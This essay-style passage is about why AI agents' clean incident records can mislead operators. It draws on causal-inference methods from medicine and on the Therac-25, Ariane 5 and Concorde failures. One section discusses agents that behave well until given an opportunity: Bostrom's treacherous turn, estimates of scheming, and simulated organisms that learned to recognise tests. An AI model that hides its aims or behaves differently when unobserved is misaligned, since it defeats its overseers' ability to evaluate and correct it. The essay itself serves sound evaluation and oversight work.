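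The table uses one prior that fits all three beliefs to show why old evidence has so little effect. The last column gives the belief after 1,000 clean winter scenarios and 200 clean summer ones.

| Possibility | Winter failure rate | Summer failure rate | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe in both | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 70% | 84.7% |
| Safe only in summer | Always fails | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 0% |
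| Safe only in winter | 0 | Just over 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 11.2% |
| Unsafe in both | Just over 1 in 1,000 | Just over 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 4.1% |

The winter record is evidence against the car being unsafe in both seasons, but it also makes it more probable that the car is safe only in winter. With this prior, confidence in the summer claim peaks at about 86 percent after about 2,200 winter scenarios and then declines, because the best explanation for a very long clean winter record is that winter driving was perfectly safe. Zhao and colleagues found the same decline in their two-city example and called it "too good to be true".

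The table also suggests that the published confidence values are a few points too high. A prior that fits every stated belief gives 84.7 percent, so the worst case can't be as high as 89.9. Without the winter evidence, the same prior gives 82.7 percent instead of the published 84.4. The exchange rate is more reliable, at about 160 summer scenarios for 1,000 winter ones.

This result depends on the assessor's 90 percent confidence that summer is no worse. If the assessor lowers it to 80 percent and keeps the other beliefs, the worst-case confidence after the same 1,200 clean scenarios drops to about 76 percent, which is less than the 200 summer scenarios alone would have supported.

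Even 80 percent would usually be hard to defend for an agent about to get wider permissions. The car faced fewer difficult scenarios in summer, whereas wider permissions usually raise the incident rate. The theorem is better suited to changes that should lower the rate, such as moving an agent with the same permissions and reviewers to a department with simpler requests. An operator might try a weaker assumption, such as that open work is at most ten times as risky as sheltered work, but would need evidence for that limit. In the 10,000-task example, open work was 500 times as risky.

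### An agent that waits for an opportunity

So far the agent has been the same in both settings and only its surroundings have changed. A harder case is an agent that behaves well only until it has an opportunity to do something else. Bayes' theorem shows what its sheltered record is worth:

odds after the record = odds before × P(clean record | agent waits) ÷ P(clean record | agent is reliable)

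The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. If the sheltered setting offers no opportunity, the waiting agent behaves exactly as the reliable one would, including making occasional honest mistakes. The two probabilities are then equal, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, however many tasks the record covers.

A clean record can even make the waiting agent more likely overall, because it eliminates a careless one. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *How will we update about scheming?*, put the chance at about 25 percent that the first AIs able to replace top human experts will be scheming, meaning that they seek power and plot against their developers. His estimate concerns future systems, but it can serve here as an illustrative prior:

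| Type of agent | Incident rate in sheltered work | Belief before | Belief after 10,000 clean tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 1 in 100,000 | 50% | 67% |
| Careless | 1 in 1,000 | 25% | under 0.01% |
| Waits for an opportunity | 1 in 100,000 | 25% | 33% |

The operator has learned a great deal about carelessness and nothing about whether the agent is reliable or waiting.

The original version of this argument concerns much more powerful systems. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes years in which smarter AI keeps turning out to be safer. Researchers test a new system in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and its behaviour improves as its intelligence grows. It turns on them after they release it, which Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. In a passage quoted in *Treacherous turns in the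 wild* (Muehlhauser, 2021), he explains that good behaviour in the sandbox is useful to friendly and unfriendly AIs alike, since getting out would help both achieve their goals.

An AI can make this turn without having planned it. Bostrom also imagines an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being helpful and pleasant. Later it becomes able to put electrodes in the sponsor's brain, which achieves the goal more fully. A more ordinary agent might aim to reduce the number of open customer complaints. Without permission to delete complaints, it has to resolve them. Months of good service are weak evidence of what it will do once it can delete them. This is a positivity problem again, since the operator has never observed the agent with that permission.

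Muehlhauser adds a real case in which organisms came to behave differently under test without any planning. About twenty years earlier, the computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying simulated organisms and wanted to stop them from evolving to replicate faster. After each mutation, his program measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment and deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates held steady for a while and then rose again. The organisms had evolved to recognise the test inputs, which never changed, and to stop replicating in response. An operator who retires every agent that misbehaves in a sheltered setting selects agents in a similar way.

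Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal environment. The organisms evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time, so some passed the test by chance. Repeated tests would have made this strategy less effective, because an organism that fails half the time has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing ten independent tests. The likelihood ratio stays at 1 only while the agent's behaviour depends on a difference it can detect or on an opportunity it lacks, which is why experiments on whether agents recognise tests matter so much. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage in real time instead of using a separate test.

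The legal scholar John Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, objects that this kind of reasoning may prove too much. Sceptical theists defend belief in God against the problem of evil by arguing that humans can't tell whether suffering that looks pointless really is. Danaher thinks Bostrom, like them, denies that we can infer how things are from how they seem. If no amount of safe behaviour is evidence that an AI is safe, an AI already in use might be waiting for a chance to do harm. One could take this as a reason to stop all AI research, or as a sign that the argument is absurd, much like doubting that the sun will rise tomorrow because past sunrises don't logically guarantee it.

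The likelihood ratio doesn't affect predictions about more work under the same conditions, and it doesn't make the waiting agent probable. Someone who started with 1,000 to 1 odds against such an agent still has those odds, but can't cite the sheltered record as the reason for them. Other kinds of evidence can change the odds. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* describes how one researcher's estimate of the chance of scheming, in the first AIs that greatly speed up alignment research, fell from about 25 percent to about 15 percent because of how such models reason, especially how strongly their early training on human text still shapes their thinking.

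Bostrom's critics also doubt that a misaligned AI would hide its values so well while it waits. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel expects it to show its bad values before it can hide them. According to Danaher, Bostrom allows for a brief period before an AI realises that it needs to deceive, but thinks that it could quickly hide this realisation. Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, found that such disagreements can greatly change estimates of the risk, and therefore how tightly developers should confine an AI.

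If some waiting agents slip early, a clean record is evidence that an agent isn't waiting. Suppose half of them would have given themselves away during the sheltered period, and the only alternative is a reliable agent. The likelihood ratio is then 0.5, and a 25 percent prior that the agent is waiting falls to about 14 percent. If each task brings a fresh chance of a slip, a longer clean record is stronger evidence. 10,000 clean tasks would all but rule out a waiting agent if that chance is 1 in 1,000, but would lower the 25 percent only to about 23 percent if it is 1 in 100,000.

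These reductions are also valid only if somebody would have noticed a slip. Early slips would probably be small, such as requesting access the task didn't need or retrying a refused command in another form. Safeguards would stop most of them, so an agent could slip every week and still have a clean record if its operator logs only incidents.

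## Methods from medicine for comparing supervised and autonomous agents

Operators often let an agent act alone on some tasks and review its actions on others. If they chose which tasks to review, comparing the two incident rates to decide whether review is still needed can point them in the wrong direction. Medical researchers have the same problem when doctors choose who gets a drug, and they have developed several ways to deal with it.

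### Confounding by indication

Doctors learn to prescribe digoxin, an old heart drug, to their sicker patients. Ziff, Lane and colleagues (2015), in *Safety and efficacy of digoxin*, reviewed 52 studies and found that digoxin users were older than the patients in the comparison groups, had weaker hearts and took more diuretics. How dangerous the drug looked depended on the type of analysis:

| Type of analysis | Risk of death with digoxin, relative to no digoxin |
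|---|---|
| No adjustment | 1.76 |
| Adjusted for recorded differences between patients | 1.61 |
| Users matched to non-users who were equally likely to get the drug | 1.18 |
| Randomised trials | 0.99 |

This is confounding by indication, bias that arises when the reason for choosing a treatment also affects the outcome. Sicker patients were more likely to get digoxin and more likely to die, so the drug appeared to cause deaths that were due to the disease. Adjustment removed only part of the bias, presumably because medical records don't contain everything a doctor notices. The rows pool different studies, and the trials enrolled only patients with heart failure, so the method of analysis may not explain the whole drop. But digoxin looked more dangerous in studies where users and non-users differed more at the start, for example in how many took diuretics.

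Operators grant AI agents autonomy on the tasks least likely to go wrong, which makes autonomy look safe. This is the opposite of the bias with digoxin, which looked dangerous because doctors gave it to the patients most likely to die. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) describes a related bias in the logs of coding assistants, where the difficulty of a code repository may affect both which assistant a developer picks and whether the assistant's patch works.

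### A safer-looking mode that is twice as risky

Suppose an operator has logged 20,000 tasks, half of them autonomous and half supervised. The numbers are invented.

| | Autonomous | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
| Low-hazard tasks | 8 incidents in 8,000 (0.10%) | 1 incident in 2,000 (0.05%) |
| High-hazard tasks | 80 incidents in 2,000 (4%) | 160 incidents in 8,000 (2%) |
| All tasks | 88 incidents in 10,000 (0.88%) | 161 incidents in 10,000 (1.61%) |

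Overall, supervised tasks had incidents 1.83 times as often as autonomous ones. But within each hazard class, autonomous tasks had incidents twice as often as supervised ones. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens here because 80 percent of the autonomous tasks were low-hazard and 80 percent of the supervised tasks were high-hazard.

Standardisation removes the distortion by applying both sets of class rates to the same mix of tasks. For an even mix:

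- Autonomous: 0.5 × 0.10% + 0.5 × 4% = 2.05%
- Supervised: 0.5 × 0.05% + 0.5 × 2% = 1.03%

Inverse probability weighting gives the same answer. It weights each task by 1 divided by the chance that a task of its class ran in the mode it did. Since 80 percent of low-hazard tasks ran autonomously, each autonomous low-hazard task counts as 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 tasks. Only 20 percent of high-hazard tasks ran autonomously, so each of these counts as 5. The weights are reversed for supervised tasks. The weighted autonomous record has 8 × 1.25 + 80 × 5 = 410 incidents in 20,000 tasks, or 2.05 percent. The weighted supervised record has 1 × 5 + 160 × 1.25 = 205 incidents in 20,000 tasks, or 1.03 percent. Weighting has no advantage over standardisation with only two classes, but it helps when a log contains dozens of details about each task, because the analyst can use them all to estimate a single chance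 of autonomy instead of splitting the log into thousands of small classes.

Both methods assume that, within a class, the choice of mode was unrelated to the task's risk. This assumption fails if the hazard labels are poor. The next table shows the standardised rates when the log puts a random share of the tasks in the wrong class.

| Share of tasks in the wrong class | Autonomous | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
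| None | 2.05% | 1.03% |
| 10% | 1.50% | 1.30% |
| 20% | 1.19% | 1.46% |
| 50% (labels are worthless) | 0.88% | 1.61% |

With one label in ten wrong, most of the difference disappears. With one in five wrong, autonomy looks safer even after the adjustment.

Accurate labels don't help much if one class has very few tasks. Suppose the agent had run only 20 high-hazard tasks autonomously instead of 2,000. At an incident rate of 4 percent, it would have a 44 percent chance of completing all 20 without an incident. If it did, the operator would enter zero for that class and get a standardised autonomous rate of 0.05 percent, about a twentieth of the supervised rate. The record would satisfy positivity, but 20 tasks without an incident are compatible with incident rates as high as 14 percent.

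### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

An operator can never be sure that the log contains everything that influenced the choice of mode. The E-value measures how strong a missing factor would have to be to explain a result. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, a theoretical paper from February, propose using it in studies of how automation affects harm. If RR is the ratio of the two incident rates, with the larger on top, then

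E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

The formula comes from a limit on how much a hidden factor can distort a ratio. If the factor is *a* times as common in one group as in the other, and multiplies the incident rate by *b*, it can inflate the ratio by a factor of at most *ab* ÷ (*a* + *b* − 1). Setting *a* and *b* equal and solving for the value at which this limit equals RR gives E.

For the crude ratio of 1.83, E is about 3.1. A factor that was 3.1 times as common among supervised tasks and multiplied the incident rate by 3.1 could produce this ratio even if supervision had no effect. In the example, high-hazard tasks are 4 times as common in the supervised group and have 40 times the incident rate, so hazard class could distort the ratio by a factor of up to 3.7. Hazard class distorts the ratio by almost that much, turning a true ratio of 0.5 into 1.83.

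Analysts normally calculate the E-value after adjusting for the factors they know about. The adjusted ratio of 2 has an E-value of 3.4. The adjusted digoxin ratio of 1.61 has an E-value of 2.6, yet the randomised trials suggest that hidden differences between patients explained most or all of that ratio. Agent tasks can easily differ in risk by a factor of 40, so an E-value of 3 or 4 is weak protection unless the operator has good hazard labels.

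Srivastava and Sah's own model has a related weakness because it assumes that the chance of a failure doesn't depend on the level of automation. Otherwise, it multiplies probabilities much like the formula for expected recorded incidents. They acknowledge that the assumption could be wrong, for example if companies test highly automated systems more thoroughly. It is also wrong whenever operators automate the easy tasks first.

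### Negative controls

A negative control is an outcome that autonomy could not affect but the suspected bias would. It can reveal a hidden bias without identifying its cause. *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked*, a guide for junior researchers, lists negative controls among the partial remedies for missing data on confounders.

For an agent, the operator could use incidents from before the agent was deployed. Suppose staff used to do the same work by hand and had incidents on 0.1 percent of low-hazard tasks and 2 percent of high-hazard ones. The work the agent now does autonomously would have had an incident rate of 0.48 percent, and the work it now does under supervision 1.62 percent. The agent can't have caused a difference that existed before it was deployed, so the two groups of tasks must have differed in risk from the start. Adjusting for hazard class should make the difference disappear.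 If some of it remains, the hazard classes don't capture something that influenced the choice of mode.

This only works if the control is sensitive to the same bias as the real outcome. Staff and agents may find different tasks difficult. For example, a long-serving employee might know which of two similarly named databases is live, while an agent might not. Old incidents could then be equally common in both groups of tasks even though one group is much riskier for the agent. A difference in the control is therefore good evidence of bias, but finding no difference is weaker evidence that the comparison is fair.

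### Instrumental variables

An instrument is something that changes how often the agent works autonomously but has no other connection to incidents. A randomly assigned default setting is a good example. Some users will override the default, so the operator can't compare the two groups as if one had used autonomy and the other hadn't.

Medical trials have the same problem when patients don't take their assigned treatment. The Women's Health Initiative, a large US study, randomly assigned 16,608 women to combined hormone therapy after menopause or to a placebo. Almost 40 percent of those assigned the therapy stopped taking it early, and 9 percent of the placebo group started hormone therapy. In *Instrumental Variable Methods Reveal Larger Effects of Menopausal Hormone Therapy*, Angrist, Kowalski and colleagues used the random assignment as an instrument for taking the therapy. Assignment to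 the therapy raised the share of women who took it for at least a year by 82 percentage points and led to 119 additional serious health events per 10,000 women. Dividing 119 by 0.82 gives 145 additional events per 10,000 women who took the therapy because of their assignment.

The same calculation works for the agent. Suppose users who default to autonomy run 70 percent of their tasks autonomously, and users who default to supervision run 20 percent autonomously. With the rates in the example and an even mix of tasks, the two groups would have incident rates of 1.74 and 1.23 percent. Dividing the difference of 0.51 percentage points by 0.5, the difference in the share of tasks run autonomously, gives about 1 point, which is the true effect of autonomy.

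The result applies only to tasks whose mode the default changed. If users accept the default on low-hazard tasks but always choose for themselves on high-hazard ones, the calculation gives 0.05 points. That figure is correct for low-hazard tasks but does not apply to high-hazard ones. The calculation also assumes that the default never leads anyone to choose the opposite mode.

Without a random default, an operator has to look for an instrument in the log, and most candidates are questionable. Reviewer availability might seem usable if the agent goes ahead without approval whenever no reviewer is free, but busy periods may also bring harder tasks and leave fewer people to notice damage. Srivastava and Sah suggest comparing cases just above and below a threshold for human review. If refunds over $500 need approval, the operator could compare refunds of $490 and $510. The operator would learn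 little from this about a refund of $50,000, and the comparison is unreliable if staff or the agent split large refunds to stay under the limit.

### Outcomes of blocked actions

Comparisons also suffer because approval logs don't show what refused actions would have done. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) describes the same gap in bail decisions, where a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases them. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, encountered it as a graduate student advising a company on small loans. When the AI system and a loan officer disagreed, repayment data could show who was right only if the officer had approved the loan, because refused loans had no repayment data.

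D'Amour explains that the uncertainty grows with the share of cases that the human refused and the AI would have accepted. An agent under review proposed every action that reviewers refused, so all refused actions count toward this share. Suppose reviewers refused an action in 300 of the 8,000 supervised high-hazard tasks, and none of those 300 tasks had an incident. If none of the refused actions would have done harm, the incident rate without review would have been 160 ÷ 8,000, or 2 percent. If all of them would have done harm, the rate would have been (160 + 300) ÷ 8,000, or 5.75 percent. These two rates are Manski bounds, which are calculated by assuming the best case for every missing outcome and then the worst. The autonomous rate of 4 percent falls between them. If the autonomous and supervised tasks were equally hazardous, about 160 of the 300 refused actions would have done harm.

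Srivastava and Sah recommend Manski bounds for unreported incidents, and the same method can bound the risk of full autonomy. Nobody knows how the 10,000 supervised tasks would have gone without supervision, so if all 20,000 tasks had been autonomous, the incident rate could have been anywhere from 0.44 to 50.44 percent. That range is too wide to be useful, but one assumption raises the lower end. If removing review never prevents an incident, the 161 supervised tasks with incidents would have had them anyway. The rate for full autonomy would then be at least (88 + 161) ÷ 20,000, or about 1.25 percent, which rules out the crude 0.88 percent without using hazard labels. The assumption isn't certain, since reviewers sometimes make things worse, but it is easier to defend than assuming that the two groups of tasks were equally risky.

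Comparing reviewers can help estimate some of the missing outcomes. Suppose tasks go to reviewers at random, and a strict reviewer refuses 5 percent of actions while a lenient one refuses 1 percent. The lenient reviewer's log includes the outcomes of the additional 4 percent. If the incident rate is 0.8 percentage points higher under the lenient reviewer, about one in five of those actions did harm. But the 1 percent that even the lenient reviewer refuses are probably the most dangerous, and neither log records what they would have done.

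*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) proposes an experiment for settings where a human must make the final decision. Researchers randomly choose which cases come with an AI recommendation. As D'Amour explains, this identifies the difference between how humans do with and without AI advice, but gives only bounds on how the AI would do alone. An agent's operator could similarly assign tasks at random to quick or thorough review. The results would show what thorough review adds over quick review, but would give only a range for how the agent would do without review. The method also assumes that an outcome depends only on the decision, not on who made it. An agent that acts differently when nobody reviews its work would violate that assumption.

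### Agents that failed and were withdrawn

Operators usually withdraw agents that cause trouble, so the ones still running tend to have clean records. Suppose an operator tries 100 agents. Half have an incident rate of 1 in 10,000 tasks, and half have a rate of 1 in 1,000. The operator gives each agent up to 1,000 tasks and withdraws it after its first incident. About 64 agents will finish, with a combined 64,000 tasks and no incidents. The rule of three would put the upper bound on their incident rate at about 1 in 21,000. But their true average rate is about 1 in 2,800, because about 18 of the 64 have the higher incident rate and finished without an incident by chance.

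The withdrawals helped somewhat, since the original 100 agents averaged about 1 incident in 1,800 tasks. But the survivors' clean records can't show how safe they are, because the operator kept only agents with clean records. Including the withdrawn agents gives about 36 incidents in 79,000 tasks, or 1 in 2,200, which is much closer to the truth. This calculation requires a list of every agent the operator started. In *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, Jiang and Colditz (2026) had such a list for the 200 agents they followed.

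In medicine, this is called prevalent user bias. A study of people who already take a drug leaves out those who died or fell ill soon after starting it (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026, *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies*).

### Target trial emulation

Hansford and colleagues recommend avoiding such errors by first designing the randomised trial that would answer the question, and then analysing the existing data as if they came from that trial. For an agent that issues refunds, the design might look like this:

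| Part of the trial | Version for agent logs |
|---|---|
| Eligible tasks | Refund requests that the operator would have allowed in either mode |
| Strategies | A person approves every action, or no action needs approval |
| Assignment | The mode in force when the task starts |
| Follow-up | From the start of the task until 30 days after it ends |
| Outcome | Any incident, including damage found after the task ended |
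| Analysis | Difference in incident rates, adjusted for hazard class |

Fixing the mode at the start matters because people often switch an agent to autonomy after a task has begun well. Suppose 1,000 tasks start under supervision, and halfway through, the operator switches half of the tasks still running to autonomy. Each half of a task has a 1 percent chance of an incident in either mode, and an incident ends the task. An analyst who sorts the tasks by their final mode will find about 5 incidents in 495 autonomous tasks and 15 in 505 supervised ones. Autonomy had no effect, but it seems to cut the risk by two thirds because only tasks that got through their first half without an incident could count as autonomous.

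Epidemiologists call that first half immortal time. Hansford and colleagues describe a study of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer in which immortal time made the treatment seem to cut the hazard of the outcome by 44 percent. When the researchers emulated a trial instead, they estimated a 12 percent increase, which was compatible with the real trial. To avoid this bias, the analyst copies each task into both groups at the start, drops a copy when the task departs from that copy's assigned strategy, and gives the remaining copies more weight to make up for the dropped ones. In the refund example, both "stay supervised" and "switch halfway" would then show about 20 incidents per 1,000 tasks.

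Trial emulation corrects design errors but can't supply missing data. Vart (2026) points out in *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?* that it also can't blind anyone to the treatment. In one study, people who started taking statins were 46 percent more likely to get a dementia diagnosis, possibly because they were more alert to side effects and sought help sooner. Supervised agents are at the same disadvantage because someone is there to notice their mistakes. If reviewers notice every supervised incident but only half of the autonomous ones come to light, autonomous agents that are twice as risky will appear equally safe. Comparing flag rates for supervised and autonomous sessions has the same weakness if people watch one group more closely.

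### Hormone therapy as a test case

Hormone therapy after menopause is a good test of these methods because researchers analysed the observational data before and after a large randomised trial. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* describes a 1998 meta-analysis of observational studies in which women on combined hormone therapy had 0.66 times the risk of coronary heart disease. In 2002, the Women's Health Initiative trial found 1.29 times the risk (95 percent confidence interval 1.02 to 1.63).

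In *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008) reanalyzed the Nurses' Health Study, which had earlier suggested that hormone therapy reduced heart disease. They treated the study as a series of trials, each comparing eligible women who had just started the therapy with eligible women who hadn't. The rate of heart disease among starters was 1.42 times the rate among non-starters in the first two years, but 0.96 times over the whole follow-up. The ratio was 0.84 for women within ten years of menopause and 1.12 for the others. They concluded that differences in time since menopause and length of follow-up could largely explain why the earlier results disagreed with the randomized trial.

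Hansford and colleagues put more of the blame on the original studies' inclusion of women who had already been taking hormones. The two explanations are compatible, because a study of established users misses the first years of treatment, when the risk seems to have been highest. An E-value, which is about 2.4 for the 1998 result, would not have revealed this problem. It measures only how strong a hidden common cause would have to be to explain the result, and much of the problem was which women the studies counted and when they started counting.

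The reanalysis is encouraging but not decisive. The confidence interval for the first two years runs from 0.92 to 2.20, which includes 1, the value for no effect. Hernán and colleagues also knew the trial's result when they designed their analysis. Operators who use these methods to decide whether to remove supervision won't have such a result to guide them.

Vart cites a broader comparison of emulated and real trials. The researchers picked trials that looked feasible to emulate, yet the emulated and real results disagreed on statistical significance in 28 percent of cases. For the half of the trials whose design they couldn't match closely, 50 percent disagreed. Vart compares this to flipping a coin, which is a little harsh because the emulated estimates for those trials still had a correlation of 0.53 with the real results.

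### Randomising some of the work

An agent's operator can often run a real trial more easily than a doctor can. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that, under their assumptions, a small randomised experiment and replays of each model on stored inputs are enough to estimate how well each model would perform. Adding the large usage log makes the estimate more precise, but the log alone can't remove the bias. Their proof covers single responses that don't depend on earlier ones, so it doesn't apply directly to long agent runs. Replays can also be expensive if a person has to redo the work. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) therefore proposes a way to choose which tasks a human or an agent should repeat alone when the budget is limited.

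The main drawback of randomising high-hazard work is the incidents that would result. If the true incident rates were 4 percent for autonomous agents and 2 percent for supervised ones, the operator would need to randomly assign about 1,140 high-hazard tasks to each mode for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That trial would cause about 68 incidents, 46 of them in the autonomous group, unless it ran on copies of the real systems.

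## Earlier machines whose good records ended when protection was removed

To avoid causing those 68 incidents, an operator can study older machines whose good records proved misleading. The Therac-25 and Ariane 5 reused software from earlier models but lacked the conditions that had kept its faults harmless. Concorde lost no safeguard, but it had flown too little for its clean record to show that it was safe. These cases show how a good record can mislead, but not how often, because people investigated these machines only after something went wrong, and there are no accident reports for machines that lost a protection and kept working.

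### The Therac-20 and the Therac-25

The Therac-20 was a radiotherapy machine that treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. Its software contained a fault that later contributed to deaths on the Therac-25, but *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that the fault injured nobody on the Therac-20. The designers had added a computer to an older machine for convenience and kept that machine's hardware protections. These included independent circuits that monitored the electron beam and stopped it from turning on when the settings were wrong.

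The fault did leave traces at a University of Chicago centre that used its Therac-20 for teaching. Ever since the centre got the machine, fuses had blown and breakers had tripped up to three times a week when a new class of students started, then not again for months. The students set off the fault by making unusual typing mistakes and correcting them in unusual ways.

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), one of the Therac-20's two makers, reused some of that machine's software in the Therac-25 but decided not to duplicate all its hardware protections. In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL left out programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion and gave no reason for the figure.

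Therac-25 radiation therapy machines ran from 1983, apparently without incident until June 1985. Between then and January 1987, the 11 machines in use gave six massive overdoses, some of them fatal. In the two accidents at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, the operator entered one type of beam and changed it within about eight seconds, while the software was still setting the magnets. The screen showed the change, but the software had stopped checking for changes, so it set part of the machine for the first beam and part for the second. Operators needed practice to type that fast, so the risk could increase the longer a clinic used the machine without an accident.

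AECL also made the record look cleaner than it was. After the first Tyler overdose in March 1986, the company told the clinic that an overdose was impossible and that there had been no earlier accidents. By then a hospital in Ontario had reported an accident, and a patient in Georgia had sued. The Tyler clinic looked for an electrical problem, found none and put the machine back into service on 7 April, four days before the second overdose.

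The Chicago centre's physicist, Frank Borger, heard about Tyler and spent two months working out that the same fault was blowing his fuses. A different software fault caused a later overdose in Yakima, Washington, so fixing the first had not made the machine safe. AECL eventually added an independent hardware shutdown, among many other changes. An official at the US Food and Drug Administration wrote that the agency couldn't be certain all the dangerous software faults were gone, but was confident the new safety features would prevent catastrophe.

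Leveson and Turner conclude that heavy use of software in one system doesn't make it safe in another, because safety is a property of the whole system. Nobody officially investigated the accidents, so they relied on lawsuits, letters and agency memos, and some details of how AECL developed the software remain unknown. About 30 years later, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. Such a backup may fail along with the system it is supposed to protect. Summer Yue's approval rule had this weakness because it existed only in the agent's instructions.

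### Ariane 4 and Ariane 5

The navigation unit on Europe's Ariane 4 rocket worked well enough that engineers put nearly the same unit and software on Ariane 5. The first Ariane 5 broke up on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the official inquiry board's report, traces the loss to a number too large for the space the software had reserved for it.

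The number depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The software converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can't hold a value above 32,767. Engineers had found seven variables that could cause an overflow error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the computer's workload and partly because they believed these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. They were right about the velocity figure on Ariane 4, which gained horizontal speed too slowly to reach the limit during the roughly 40 seconds of flight when the calculation ran.

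Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. The backup navigation unit shut down about 37 seconds into the launch sequence, and the active unit followed within a tenth of a second. The main computer then processed the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't occurred. The rocket turned so sharply that the airflow tore it apart.

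The backup unit didn't help because it ran the same software on the same data. Its designers had planned for random hardware faults, which rarely affect two units at once.

The calculation that failed had no purpose on Ariane 5. It helped Ariane 4 restart a countdown after a late hold, which had happened once, in 1989. Engineers kept it so that both rockets would share the same software, and the board presumed they thought it unwise to change software that worked well.

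No number of Ariane 4 flights would have exposed the software to the speeds that caused the failure. This was a hazard class with no record, so the rule of three gives no useful bound for it. Engineers could have tested for the failure on the ground by feeding simulated Ariane 5 flight data into the real unit. But the project partners had agreed to leave the new trajectory out of the unit's specification, and a plan to include the real units in full simulations was dropped in 1992, partly because engineers considered them already qualified. When investigators ran the software with the actual flight data after the accident, it failed in the same way.

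### Concorde

Concorde, the supersonic airliner that entered service in 1976, had no fatal accident until 25 July 2000. The industry usually measured safety by hull losses (aircraft damaged beyond economic repair) per million flights. Concorde's rate before that accident was zero, which made it statistically the safest plane, as Phillips (2000) wrote in *With One Crash, Concorde Ranks Last in Safety*.

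That zero came from about 84,000 flights, according to *Accident on 25 July 2000 at La Patte d'Oie in Gonesse*, by the French accident investigation agency BEA. The Airbus A300 had made about 3.5 million flights. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2002) gives an average of 1.72 hull losses per million departures for all jet types since 1959. The table shows how likely 84,000 flights without a hull loss would be at that rate and at higher ones.

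| True hull-loss rate | Expected losses in 84,000 flights | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| Average for all jets | 0.14 | 87% |
| 5 times the average | 0.72 | 49% |
| 10 times the average | 1.4 | 24% |
| 20 times the average | 2.9 | 6% |

By the rule of three, Concorde's record ruled out only loss rates above about 36 per million flights, 21 times the average. To show that it was no worse than average, Concorde would have needed about 1.7 million flights without a loss, which would have taken about 500 years at the pace it flew.

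Low exposure was one reason for the clean record. Purvis, a Boeing official whom Phillips quotes, also credited special maintenance and crews who were "the cream of the crop". Another reason was that no earlier tyre failure had started a fire. BEA found 57 earlier cases of burst or deflated tyres. Twelve damaged the wings or fuel tanks, including six that punctured a tank. Concorde's tyres failed about once in 1,500 flights, compared with about once in 100,000 on long-haul aircraft such as the Airbus A340, though the A340 rate is probably too low because airlines don't report every failure. Twenty-two of the Concorde failures happened on take-off. If 22 such failures pass without a fire, the chance that the next one starts a fire could still be as high as 13 percent.

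The first and worst of the punctures happened near Washington in 1979, when wheel and tyre debris pierced three tanks and fuel leaked at 4 kilograms a second. The crew landed safely after 24 minutes. In a study that followed, the manufacturer, Aérospatiale, found that tyre bursts were more likely and more harmful than engineers had assumed when they certified the aircraft. It judged the fire risk limited, in part because the holes and the leak were small. The authorities required stronger wheels and tyres, a system to detect underinflated tyres and an inspection before each take-off. They considered reinforcing the underside of the wings but decided after tests that this was unnecessary. They never reopened the question, because later incidents revealed no particular weakness in the structure.

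Nobody removed a safeguard before the Concorde crash in 2000, but the damage was larger than in earlier incidents. During take-off, a metal strip that had fallen off another airliner five minutes earlier cut a tyre, releasing a piece that weighed 4.5 kilograms. BEA concluded that the piece probably struck a full fuel tank, sending a shock through the structure and the fuel that pushed out another section of the tank. The fuel caught fire, two engines lost thrust and the aircraft crashed.

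A single loss in 84,000 flights raised Concorde's hull-loss rate from zero to 12 per million departures, seven times the average and among the worst of any jet. This ranking was not much better supported than its earlier ranking, based on no losses. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 66 per million, and an aircraft of average safety would have had a 13 percent chance of at least one loss in as many flights.

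The tyre failures were a better guide to the danger, but BEA considered the crash unpredictable even with a deep analysis of every earlier incident. The trend was also reassuring, with tyre failures on take-off falling from 5.4 per 10,000 flights before 1982 to 0.6 after 1994. The 1979 measures and later changes made failures rarer but did little to limit the damage if a large piece of tyre hit a tank. After the crash, the authorities grounded the fleet and required flexible tank linings and a new type of tyre before it could return to service.

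### How people judge near misses

The blown fuses in Chicago and the punctured tanks near Washington were near misses. Experiments suggest that people often become less cautious after such events. *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argues that organisations and managers learn little from near misses because they evaluate them as successes, and so feel safer. The paper distinguishes this felt risk from the risk calculated from the statistics. In one experiment, all participants saw the same failure data, but only one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses, so any difference between the groups' choices would come from that paragraph.

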